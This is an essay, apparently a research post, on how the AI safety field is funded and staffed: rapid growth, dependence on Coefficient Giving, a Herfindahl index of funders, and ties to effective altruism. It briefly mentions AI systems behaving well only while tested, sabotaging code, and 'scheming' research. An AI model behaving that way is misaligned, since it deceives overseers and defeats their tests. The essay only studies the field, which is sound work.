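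Coefficient Giving says the shift towards AI sped up because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI systems that write software largely on their own, and the growth of AI companies' revenues. It also expects new donors and wants to have organisations ready for their money. The developments in AI would have been a reason for any attentive funder to act. Preparing for new donors is a philanthropist's reason, and it encourages growth before there is demand for it, which a government or a company probably would not do.

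The rise of AI seems to explain most of the acceleration since about 2021. Early philanthropic funding better explains why there were already people to hire, organisations to enlarge and research to continue. Testing this would require a similar danger that became just as prominent without an early funder, and there is no obvious one. Biosecurity is the closest to the opposite case, a field with a funder but no product as famous as ChatGPT. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its grants there too, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025. But the two fields are not independent, because part of the case for biosecurity is fear of what AI might help people do with biology.

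### The cost of growing quickly

A fast-growing field is full of beginners. If nobody leaves and growth is steady at *g* a year, the share of people with less than *T* years in the field is

1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*T*.

At 21% annual growth, 44% of the people in the field have been there for less than three years. The share is 64% at 40% growth, and would be 88% if the field doubled every year. These figures overstate how inexperienced the researchers are, because some newcomers are established scientists from other fields, but even those scientists have no memory of which ideas the field tried before they arrived.

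AI safety fellowships, which usually last a few months and pair newcomers with a mentor, expect to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the 1,100 who worked in the whole field in September 2025. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of all 2026 graduates were to do so, they would need at least 1,600 jobs, but a field of 1,100 people growing at 40% a year would add only about 440. Other programmes probably place fewer of their fellows, and some people attend more than one, but many graduates will still have to work elsewhere.

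Organisations complain that they cannot find enough senior researchers. Because mentors are scarce, managers choose recruits who need little supervision, which leaves promising beginners with nobody to learn from. Three years after it opened, the Kennedy Institute had fewer than three graduate students for each full-time scholar. If a quarter of the people in AI safety could supervise fellows, each would have to take on seven to nine a year. Fellowships are much shorter than doctorates, so each supervisor would have fewer fellows at any one time, but the fellows would also have less time to learn to tell a good result from a bad one.

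Grant evaluation is under similar strain. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion, or about $23 million for each of the 43 grant staff Manifund counts on its AI-focused teams. There is precedent for this load. In 1932, Weaver's whole division had the equivalent of about $47 million a year, and he ran it with a small staff. But his typical project grant was roughly $480,000 in today's money, so one bad choice cost little. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, recently approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, which will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

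Coefficient Giving has also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medallist, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. His record was already well known, and speed is valuable if dangerous AI systems are close, but faster decisions leave less time for anyone to notice a mistake.

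The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended about $63 million, at least twice what the fund had expected to give. The head of the organisation that runs the fund said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some of its evaluators, and that some applications they wanted to fund did not go forward. The fund's rules had also changed, with a second donor and new tracks, so growth may not have been the only cause of these problems.

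More money could make this worse before it makes it better. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) separates the amount that could reach the field over the next decade from the amount the field could use well. The amount it could use well depends on how quickly researchers, managers and grantmakers gain experience, which donors can support but can't simply buy.

None of this proves that the average piece of AI safety research has got worse, and there is no good measure of its quality. Bioethics suggests a subtler problem, which is that a field that trains 2,000 newcomers in a year will teach them whatever material it has ready. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, instructors needed a textbook, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two early bioethicists, was already available. A generation of doctors learned to discuss ethics in terms of its four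 principles (autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm). These may have been the right principles, but the schools adopted them largely because they needed something to teach.

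## Dependence on a few funders

Most of the money behind AI safety's recent growth came from a single grantmaker. Funding can also be concentrated in the sense that a donor puts most of a budget into one field, as Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation did when he reportedly spent about 80% of his science division's money on molecular biology. That share doesn't show how much biologists depended on the foundation, because it doesn't account for their other funding. A foundation could spend its whole budget on cancer research and still supply less than 1% of the field's money.

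For years, AI safety was a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving, even though the field depended on its money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted $336 million for AI safety out of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given in total, or about 12%. Yet the $46 million it gave to AI safety in 2023 was more than half of what the field's three main funds gave that year. AI safety has since grown to about 40% of the organisation's giving.

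### An index of concentration

Economists measure how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl index, which works equally well for donors. If the funders' shares of a field's money are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, written as fractions, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The concentration index *H*, the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, equals 1 when one funder pays for everything and approaches 0 when many small donors share the cost. Its reciprocal, 1/*H*, is the number of equal funders that would give the same index. Suppose one funder supplies 60% of a field's money and four others supply 10% each. Then *H* = 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so the field's five funders are as concentrated as 2.5 equal ones.

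Squaring the shares gives the largest funder most of the weight. If its share is *s*, the index can't fall below *s*², so the field can't have the equivalent of more than 1/*s*² equal funders. Replacing the four small funders in the example with a million tiny ones would raise that number only from 2.5 to 2.8. For it to reach ten, the largest funder's share would have to fall below 32%.

### Who pays for AI safety

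The table applies the index to philanthropic money. The 2023 column covers only three funds. *An overview* estimated their giving from grant databases. The later columns use Manifund's figures, which are partly guesses. A dash means there is no figure.

| Funder | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 57% | 72% | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0% | 13% |
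| Longview Philanthropy | – | 11% | 11% |
| Macroscopic | – | 5% | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 37% | 6% | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | – | 0% | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | 3% | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | 2% | 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Others | – | 1% | 2% |
| **Herfindahl index** | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
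| **Equal funders** | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

SFF, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave nearly two-thirds as much as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2023. By 2025, SFF's giving had risen only from about $30 million to $35 million, while Coefficient Giving's had risen to about $409 million. Using Coefficient Giving's own, narrower total of $351 million for 2025 would lower its share to 69% and the index to 0.50, but funding would still be as concentrated as if it came from two equal funders.

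The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, typically to individuals and small projects. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund, the Transformative AI Fund, replaced it. The Long-Term Future Fund was never a fully separate source of money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million, nearly half of what the fund granted that year.

The marked improvement forecast for 2026 depends on the least certain figures. If Longview and Macroscopic only repeat their 2025 giving, the OpenAI Foundation's grants slip into 2027, and everyone else gives as expected, Coefficient Giving's share would again be 72% and the index would be 0.53, almost unchanged. More money from Longview would not change the forecast much. Manifund earlier estimated Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million rather than $200 million, and the higher figure gives the equivalent of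 3.3 equal funders instead of 3.0.

AI safety has many small funders. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database of AI safety grants in August 2026 with more than 700 funders, and by November it had more than 800. The database includes rough guesses for funders that publish nothing, but even a large error in the count would barely change the index, because hardly any of the 800 are big enough to affect it.

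Including company and government money lowers the index, but how much depends on how one counts it. For 2023, *An overview* put the cost of the safety teams at four companies at $32 million and academic work at $11 million. Most of the academic money came from a programme at the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. Dividing the company money equally among the four and adding both sums to the table's figures gives an index of 0.22, equivalent to 4.5 equal funders. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the government programme, so even that was not wholly independent.

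For 2025, the number of equal funders depends on which of the disputed counts of company staff is used. *An overview* put the yearly cost of one employee at $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic and $400,000 at DeepMind. At those rates, the 105 people in the narrow count cost $55 million, and the field has the equivalent of 2.2 equal funders. The 373 people in the broad count, at $600,000 each, cost $224 million, which raises the number to 3.4. Both results are probably too low, since they use 2023 costs and leave out governments. The philanthropic index is a better guide for researchers outside the companies who need grants, because a company's spending on its own staff does little to help them.

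Even this index makes an outsider's position look better than it is, because many funders choose grantees without inviting applications. The Astralis Foundation does not take unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety work. An outsider whom Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to the other funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications, but together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total.

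### The renaming of Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Outsiders treated the two as the same organisation, which was awkward when it was trying to recruit other donors. The old name had also become less accurate. In 2014 "open" referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency, which included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but the staff gave up that level of transparency as the organisation grew.

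The main practical change was that the organisation turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. One model was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, for which twelve partners had committed more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and the figure passed $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of everything it gave. Some of that money went to lead and economic growth. If a fifth of its AI money also came from others, which is only a guess, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 rather than 72%.

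This would make AI safety less dependent on one couple's fortune but no less dependent on one staff's judgement, because donors to a Coefficient Giving fund rely on the same grantmakers who advise Good Ventures. Conversely, Moskovitz put up $29 million of the roughly $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, where part-time evaluators with no formal tie to Coefficient Giving judged the applications. The table lists this money under SFF, but a count by donor would list it under Moskovitz, and his critics and defenders might reasonably disagree about which count is right.

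In AI safety, Coefficient Giving has usually advised other donors on their own grants instead of pooling their money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains why. In policy work, the source of a grant affects what the recipient can do with it. A conservative group gains credibility from having conservative donors, as does a group working on European law from having European donors. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

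Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures. If an organisation lets one donor supply at most a fraction *c* of its budget, each dollar from anyone else makes room for *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from that donor. At a limit of one half, each outside dollar makes room for one more from that donor. GiveWell lets Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving cover no more than 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017), so each outside dollar makes room for only 25 cents. Such limits protect an organisation's independence, but they also stop it from growing faster than its other donors allow.

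Some grantees are far from such a limit. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI averages nearly $23 million a year, while Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists two grants from SFF in 2026 totalling $646,000. A longer list of donors can also hide dependence on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of that safety research organisation, including Coefficient Giving. If, hypothetically, one of the five gave 80% and the others 5% each, FAR.AI would have the equivalent of 1.5 funders.

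### One large patron or several

The best argument for a dominant patron is that it can wait for results. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety for seven years before ChatGPT with little to show for it. A patron with many rivals might have moved to a cause where its own contribution was easier to see. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, which allows for decades of support. The obvious objection is that a patient donor can also persist in a mistake, and that nobody else has enough money to correct it.

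A large patron can also coordinate a field. It sees most of the proposals, so it can notice when three groups are doing the same work and when nobody is doing some other job. It can start an organisation at full size, as Coefficient Giving did with its $160 million for Resolution, which was more than all the other funders in the table gave in 2025 combined. It also spares people paperwork. When Manifund's new grantmaking.ai programme gave away $1 million in 2026, 33 of 581 applicants received money. If each application took two days, together they took more than 1,100 working days, most of which went into unsuccessful applications.

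The conservative legal movement is the best historical example of coordination among a few funders. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why the movement's public-interest law firms were doing badly. He wanted them to specialise in issues rather than regions, depend less on business, and compete for ideas in the universities. Other conservative donors read the report, and Muehlhauser recounts that by the 1990s many had moved their money from the old firms to groups that followed Horowitz's advice. One report could hardly have redirected a movement with 100,000 small donors. But if Horowitz had been wrong, the same few donors could have taken the whole movement in the wrong direction.

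Having several funders gives less protection against mistakes when their errors are correlated. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of overlooking a promising line of research. Three funders who judge independently would all overlook it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they follow the same equally fallible adviser on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest, the figure rises to about 16%, so most of the benefit of having three funders depends on their judging independently.

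Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and that by 2025 it was trying to catch up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund started in 2023, had already been making grants in that area. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives another example. In August 2023, four people with budgets to give away on Manifund's platform put up $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and does not mention in that document the grants that achieved little. The example still suggests a sensible division of labour in which small funders try things and a large one pays for those that work.

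Someone who prefers a single patron could argue that having several funders does not guarantee different opinions. The people who give away AI safety money overlap a good deal. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors share evaluations, and the man who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both SFF and Lightcone Commons. A large patron can also encourage some internal disagreement. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while others work on longer timescales. These points are fair, but they weaken the case for the present small funders more than the case for having independent ones.

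Self-censorship is much harder to study, because people who decide not to criticise a funder rarely leave a record of it. The incentive is clear, though, since a researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken may want a grant from it next year, and so may the researcher's employer. Funders do notice what people say in public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. SFF was within its rights, and with 3% of the field's money it can't shut anyone out. The same decision by a funder with more than half of the money could end a career in the field, even if the funder didn't intend that. Relying on small donors might not leave researchers freer, because an organisation that lives on thousands of subscriptions may be just as reluctant to tell its members that they are wrong.

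A dominant funder's refusal also works much like a veto. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures declines to fund some good ones. If that is true, excellent work has lacked money because the largest donor did not want to fund it and nobody else could. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from an organisation looking for donors, and because part of the gap reflects the extra value of diverse funding.

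Some projects should be blocked, though. If five funders each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a publicity campaign that would do more harm than good, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, against 10% with a single funder. Having more funders therefore makes harmful work more likely to get money, as well as good work. SFF's administrators tried a compromise in 2026 by asking nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose overall effect was in dispute. They have since stressed that the panel is advisory and cannot block grants.

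Which side has the better case depends a good deal on a field's age. In 2016 AI safety still needed basic funding, and a patient funder was more useful than a second funder's judgment. Ten years later the field has many established groups, and having one obvious source of money hurts policy work in particular. Bioethics had a healthier mix of funders within its first few years. Besides the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, the Russell Sage Foundation, two individual donors and a federal agency supported its early institutes, so no single funder could have closed all of them.

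### Environmentalism and its small donors

American environmentalism went much further in this direction, as did animal advocacy, which Muehlhauser found had also grown mostly through small donors. The Sierra Club's membership rose by about 11% a year between 1960 and 1985. If its 246,000 members in 1985 had paid equal dues and supplied all its income, it would have had 246,000 equal funders. If a single foundation had then paid half the budget, the club's funding would have been about as concentrated as that of a group with four equal funders.

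A membership like this protects a movement when one donor leaves, but less so when many cut back at once, as they may in a recession or when a problem drops out of the news. Members also tend to pay for things they can picture, such as a forest or a march. Muehlhauser notes that many environmental campaigns brought no material benefit to any funder, so people will give without getting anything back, but this doesn't show that they would fund technical research they can't judge. Small donors seem more likely to support AI safety advocacy than mathematical research.

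Small donors have so far contributed little to AI safety. *An overview* estimates that Giving What We Can, whose more than 8,000 members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, accounted for perhaps $1 million a year in AI safety funding. It would take about four million donors giving $100 each to match Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants.

Environmental groups also had seed money from foundations, but the largest of them went on to raise money from the public. AI safety has become famous but has not yet attracted a broad base of donors, even among the rich. Manifund observed in July 2026 that the big funders, except for the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had brought in few new wealthy donors.

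## Shared beliefs of funders and researchers

Most of AI safety's big philanthropic funders have strong ties to effective altruism, and so do many of the researchers they pay. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, says that effective altruists do only a small part of the world's work on global health and animal welfare but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. Funders and researchers who agree can get a lot done without arguing over first principles, but they can also make the same mistakes for years. How serious this danger is depends on what they agree about and on what happens to people who disagree.

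### Hypotheses, motives and commitments

People in a field can share a research hypothesis or a motive without shutting anyone out. A research hypothesis is a claim that researchers adopt to investigate. For example, many people in AI safety suspect that a capable AI system could learn to behave well only while people are testing it. Someone who doubts this can design an experiment, and the result could change minds on either side. A motive is a person's reason for doing the work. One researcher may want to protect the trillions of people who could live in the far future, while another wants her own children to be safe.

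An ideological commitment is a condition of entry or advancement in a field if people who reject it are less likely to be hired, funded or promoted than people who accept it and do equally good work. For example, an engineer who thinks effective altruism is misguided might build a reliable way to catch AI systems sabotaging the code they write, because she dislikes unsafe software. The field has such a condition if a grantmaker turns her down because she doesn't care enough about the far future, but not if she gets jobs and grants on the same terms as an effective altruist with an equally good method.

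A funder might decline a proposal to study racial bias in hiring software from a researcher who is not an effective altruist because it wants to prevent human extinction. If it would also decline the same proposal from an effective altruist, it is choosing which problems to fund, as every patron does.

A case in which nobody asks about the engineer's beliefs is harder to judge. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than a stranger he has to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of applicants from EA groups know someone on a hiring team, compared with 20% of equally able applicants from elsewhere. If the team accepts 30% of the people it knows and 10% of strangers, it will accept 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of the EA applicants and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% =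 14% of the others. The engineer's chances would be about a third lower than an EA applicant's. She could improve them by going to parties where she would meet people on hiring teams, so her beliefs are not strictly the obstacle. But if she avoids those parties because she can't stand EA, her beliefs still lower her chances indirectly.

The Alignment Forum, a website where many researchers publish, has a similar rule. New members need the trust of existing ones, which they can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, a larger forum for the rationalist community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Working on alignment for a living is not enough. Membership depends on participation in the community rather than belief, but the rule favours people who like the community.

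### What the surveys found

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. They asked, among other things, whether engaging with EA makes the safety work of equally talented people better or worse. The 14 answers to this question averaged 4.9, apparently on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. The standard deviation was 1.0, so the average is more than three standard errors above neutral.

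That is weaker evidence than a random sample of the field would give, because the 14 were people whom experienced staff at an EA organisation knew well. Justen and colleagues warned that the centre was less likely to know experts who think EA makes safety work worse. Those who saw a benefit mentioned sound reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. Respondents also saw drawbacks, including an air of cultishness and a tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

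An employer who thinks effective altruism improves people's research has an honest reason to prefer candidates with an EA background. Commitment to EA could therefore become a condition of advancement without anyone intending it. An engineer without an EA background could lose a job to someone who has one because the employer sees it as a sign of good judgement.

Yet a majority of the respondents thought that most EA-branded organisations wanting to help with AI safety should drop the brand. They disagreed about whether to make some EA principles a core part of the field. Those who worked on governance agreed especially strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not "into EA", and also felt strongly that most outreach should not assume an EA framework. This makes sense, because policy researchers have to persuade officials and legislators, most of whom are not involved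 in EA.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Their employer, AE Studio, also surveyed the wider EA community, bringing the total to about 375 people. The effective altruists seemed lukewarm about longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to a discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, this finding rested mainly on two questions, whether EA's shift towards longtermist causes was good and whether those causes should be its primary focus. Someone could answer no to both and still worry a great deal about AI, especially if they expect dangerous systems within their own lifetime. The respondents chose to take part, and many alignment researchers are also effective altruists, so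 the results are only a rough guide to either group.

Surveys may also count one opinion many times if respondents learned it from the same few writers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked the 17 experts it interviewed to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others. This was sensible, but people can't always tell where their opinions came from.

### Staff and careers

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, shows how closely the field's organisations are connected. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity. Transformer, which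 reported these connections, published a long criticism of this network even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

This means that someone could get career advice, a first job, a grant and a government post from people who know one another and broadly agree about AI. It doesn't show that METR's tests are biased. Personal contact also matters at the beginning. The career stories in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* often depend on a workshop, an in-person event, or someone's direct encouragement to work on a particular problem. The engineer who dislikes EA would probably have met fewer people who could encourage her in this way.

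### An epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied these connections in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The paper describes AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It covers web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Some of the research came out of Ahmed's collaborations at Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre.

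Ahmed and her co-authors begin their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. None of these steps is strange, but by the end one community has informed most of the student's big decisions, and it increasingly influences how companies, journalists and policymakers think about AI. They argue that this community's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims.

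*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn about monoculture, in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. Ahmed seems to have become more critical since. The description of the podcast interview *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* gives her view that the community is propped up by a sense of urgency it keeps reproducing.

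An ethnography can show how beliefs circulate, but not how many people in the field hold them. This one covered places where the community gathers, so it probably missed engineers who don't post on the forums. It also left out related groups such as AI ethics researchers, who focus on AI's present harms. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or just a small field in which people know one another. Even if people in the field share a forecast with all their friends, the forecast may be correct.

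### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a much more hostile argument in *First Monday*, also in 2024. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans, and most of the others expect or welcome a future transformed by technology.

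*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting that traces money between organisations, and histories of eugenics. It argues that the bundle's seven ideologies descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, share hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse, and still carry discriminatory attitudes. It counts Moskovitz and Tallinn among the billionaires who have together given the bundle tens of billions of dollars. It also argues that warnings about extinction let companies call themselves safety organisations while they build unsafe products. It favours building systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose that can be properly tested.

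Much of the argument concerns why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, introduces the paper by asking how AGI became a dominant goal. The argument is therefore only indirect evidence about people who study how to make such systems safe. The genealogy is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, and using them in a drug trial doesn't discredit the trial. Gebru and Torres offer evidence of present attitudes, but they rely heavily on quotations from prominent people and concede that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views.

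Critics have a stronger argument from the grants than from the history of eugenics. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million from donors who feared advanced AI, even though OpenAI was trying to build it.

Brennan replies from the EA side in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* and agrees that the label can expose assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual, since anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within 30 years has reason to worry about it, whatever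 they think about people who don't exist yet.

The lukewarm answers on longtermism support Brennan, but Brennan's reply does not address Ahmed's concern. If people came to expect dangerous AI through the same books, forums and friends, that factual belief is also part of what they share, and fewer people may have checked it independently than the number of believers suggests.

Some researchers have answered the charge of insularity without defending EA. The 2026 paper on epistemic norms proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials and disclose attempts to break their own results, so that outsiders could check a claim without trusting the people who made it. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broader definition of the field, which would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think it unfortunate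 that researchers and organisations tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. Their definition plainly includes the engineer and her project on hiring software.

### Conservative lawyers and their donors

The American conservative legal movement is the closest historical match, because its donors, organisers and recruits also shared an outlook. By the 1960s liberals dominated American law schools and public-interest law firms. According to Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser follows, they also had something close to a "moral monopoly", so a young lawyer who wanted to do good would naturally join them.

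Michael Horowitz's 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation examined why conservative public-interest law firms were doing badly, and also dealt with the movement's ideas and reputation. He wanted young lawyers to see that a person could be caring, moral and intellectual while rejecting the views of the left. He thought most of the movement should be near Washington, and he disliked activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases. He urged donors to prepare for a long intellectual struggle instead. Teles calls the report a turning point because it criticised almost everything conservatives had built in the law. Horowitz could be this blunt because he shared the donors' aims, so they had little reason to mistake his criticism for an attack. The two best-known firms of the next generation, founded in 1989 and 1991, won Supreme Court cases far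 more important than any the older firms had won.

Conservative students who felt out of place at liberal law schools started the Federalist Society in the early 1980s. Teles says it served four functions. It recruited students and lawyers, and its debates and leadership posts gave them knowledge and confidence. It made conservative legal ideas more respectable in the institutions that hand out professional prestige. It also created networks. Teles thinks this may have been its most important function, because without networks each new organiser would have had to find allies from scratch.

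EA student groups, AI safety fellowships and the field's forums do much the same for AI safety. Teles adds that the Federalist Society's networks were largely a by-product of meetings people attended because they enjoyed the arguments. A group that sets out mainly to recruit may put people off. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that academics had been suspicious of AI safety people, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

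The debates also changed what conservatives believed. They began with judicial restraint, the idea that judges should usually defer to legislatures, and strict constructionism, which reads the Constitution's words narrowly. Over decades of argument they gave up both for original intent, or what its drafters meant to achieve. They then abandoned that too and settled, at least provisionally, on original meaning, which is what the words meant to the public when they became law. The donors paid for these arguments despite little short-term payoff. Conservatives kept their purpose but replaced much of their doctrine, so a shared ideology evidently need not stop the members of a movement from changing their views.

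A shared outlook is riskier in AI safety than it was in the conservative legal movement. A lawyer who disliked the Federalist Society could have an excellent career without it, since liberals still ran most of the profession. A researcher who dislikes EA and wants to work on AI safety outside the companies has fewer options, because most of the field's philanthropic money comes from one funder with roots in EA. Legal conservatives also had to defend their theories before judges and professors who disagreed with them. AI safety researchers can more easily stay among people who share their views, especially when they write about systems that don't exist yet.

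### What commitment does to a field

People who are committed to a cause are more willing to wait for results. In 1938, 26 scholars met to discuss how to revive economic liberalism, but their ideas did not dominate American and British politics until about 1980. Friedrich Hayek had persuaded thinkers and donors to cultivate academics and intellectuals over the long term instead of pursuing quick political wins. People who wanted quick results would have left. AI safety also needed committed people in its early years, when the work offered little money or prestige. Recruits who believed the danger was real had a reason to join anyway.

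The same belief can make researchers too ready to accept evidence for it. A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer raises this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The paper compares this work to ape-language research of about 50 years ago, and notes that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour. It treats the danger as serious and calls for better experiments for that reason.

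Shared beliefs can narrow the questions people ask. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a culture that concentrates on the technical problem of alignment and treats the gravest risks as separate from how people use AI. Within technical work, a single approach can also become popular quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally, "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, agreement between a company and some funders influenced what many young researchers chose to work on. But the consensus was not very strict, since Hendrycks criticised it publicly while running a prominent safety organisation and Google DeepMind later reduced some of its own work in the area.

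The field's shared beliefs probably lose it the most allies in politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community preoccupied with existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. The obvious remedy is to work with people who care more about jobs, privacy or children, but according to Qureshi's notes on a podcast interview, the safety community is split over whether this would distract from the biggest dangers. Someone who joined to prevent extinction and a parent worried about chatbots and homework may each regard work on the other's concern as a waste of scarce effort.

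### Beyond effective altruism

AI safety now attracts many people who did not come through EA. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Governments and companies also hire safety researchers. Nobody appears to have published a recent count of how many people in the field consider themselves effective altruists. It is also unclear how many organisations have followed the 2023 advice to drop the EA brand. Open Philanthropy has changed its name, but this is weak evidence that it followed the advice, since neither name mentions EA and it gave other reasons.

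EA's share of the field could fall even as the number of effective altruists in it grows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of the 400 people in AI safety in 2022 were effective altruists, and that everyone stayed. If only 40% of the 700 who had joined by 2025 were effective altruists, the share would drop from 80% to about 55%, while the number rose from 320 to 600. Those who joined earlier would also have had more time to reach positions where they hire, give grants and set research priorities. Newcomers could therefore find the field much more mixed than it was in 2022, while critics see the same beliefs at the top. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still describes EA as a heavy influence on the field's direction.

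A founding group's outlook can also keep influencing a field after the group is no longer the majority. Early bioethicists tended to be more religious than doctors, more cautious about new medical techniques, and more concerned with duties than with consequences. Bioethicists are probably more varied now, and many are openly utilitarian, but Muehlhauser reports that the laws and court decisions of the early years still have an outsized effect. In AI, the nearest equivalents may be the safety frameworks in which companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI safety's way of assessing catastrophic harm has shaped these frameworks, which companies wrote internally without democratic deliberation or consultation with the affected communities.

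## Outsiders and established disciplines

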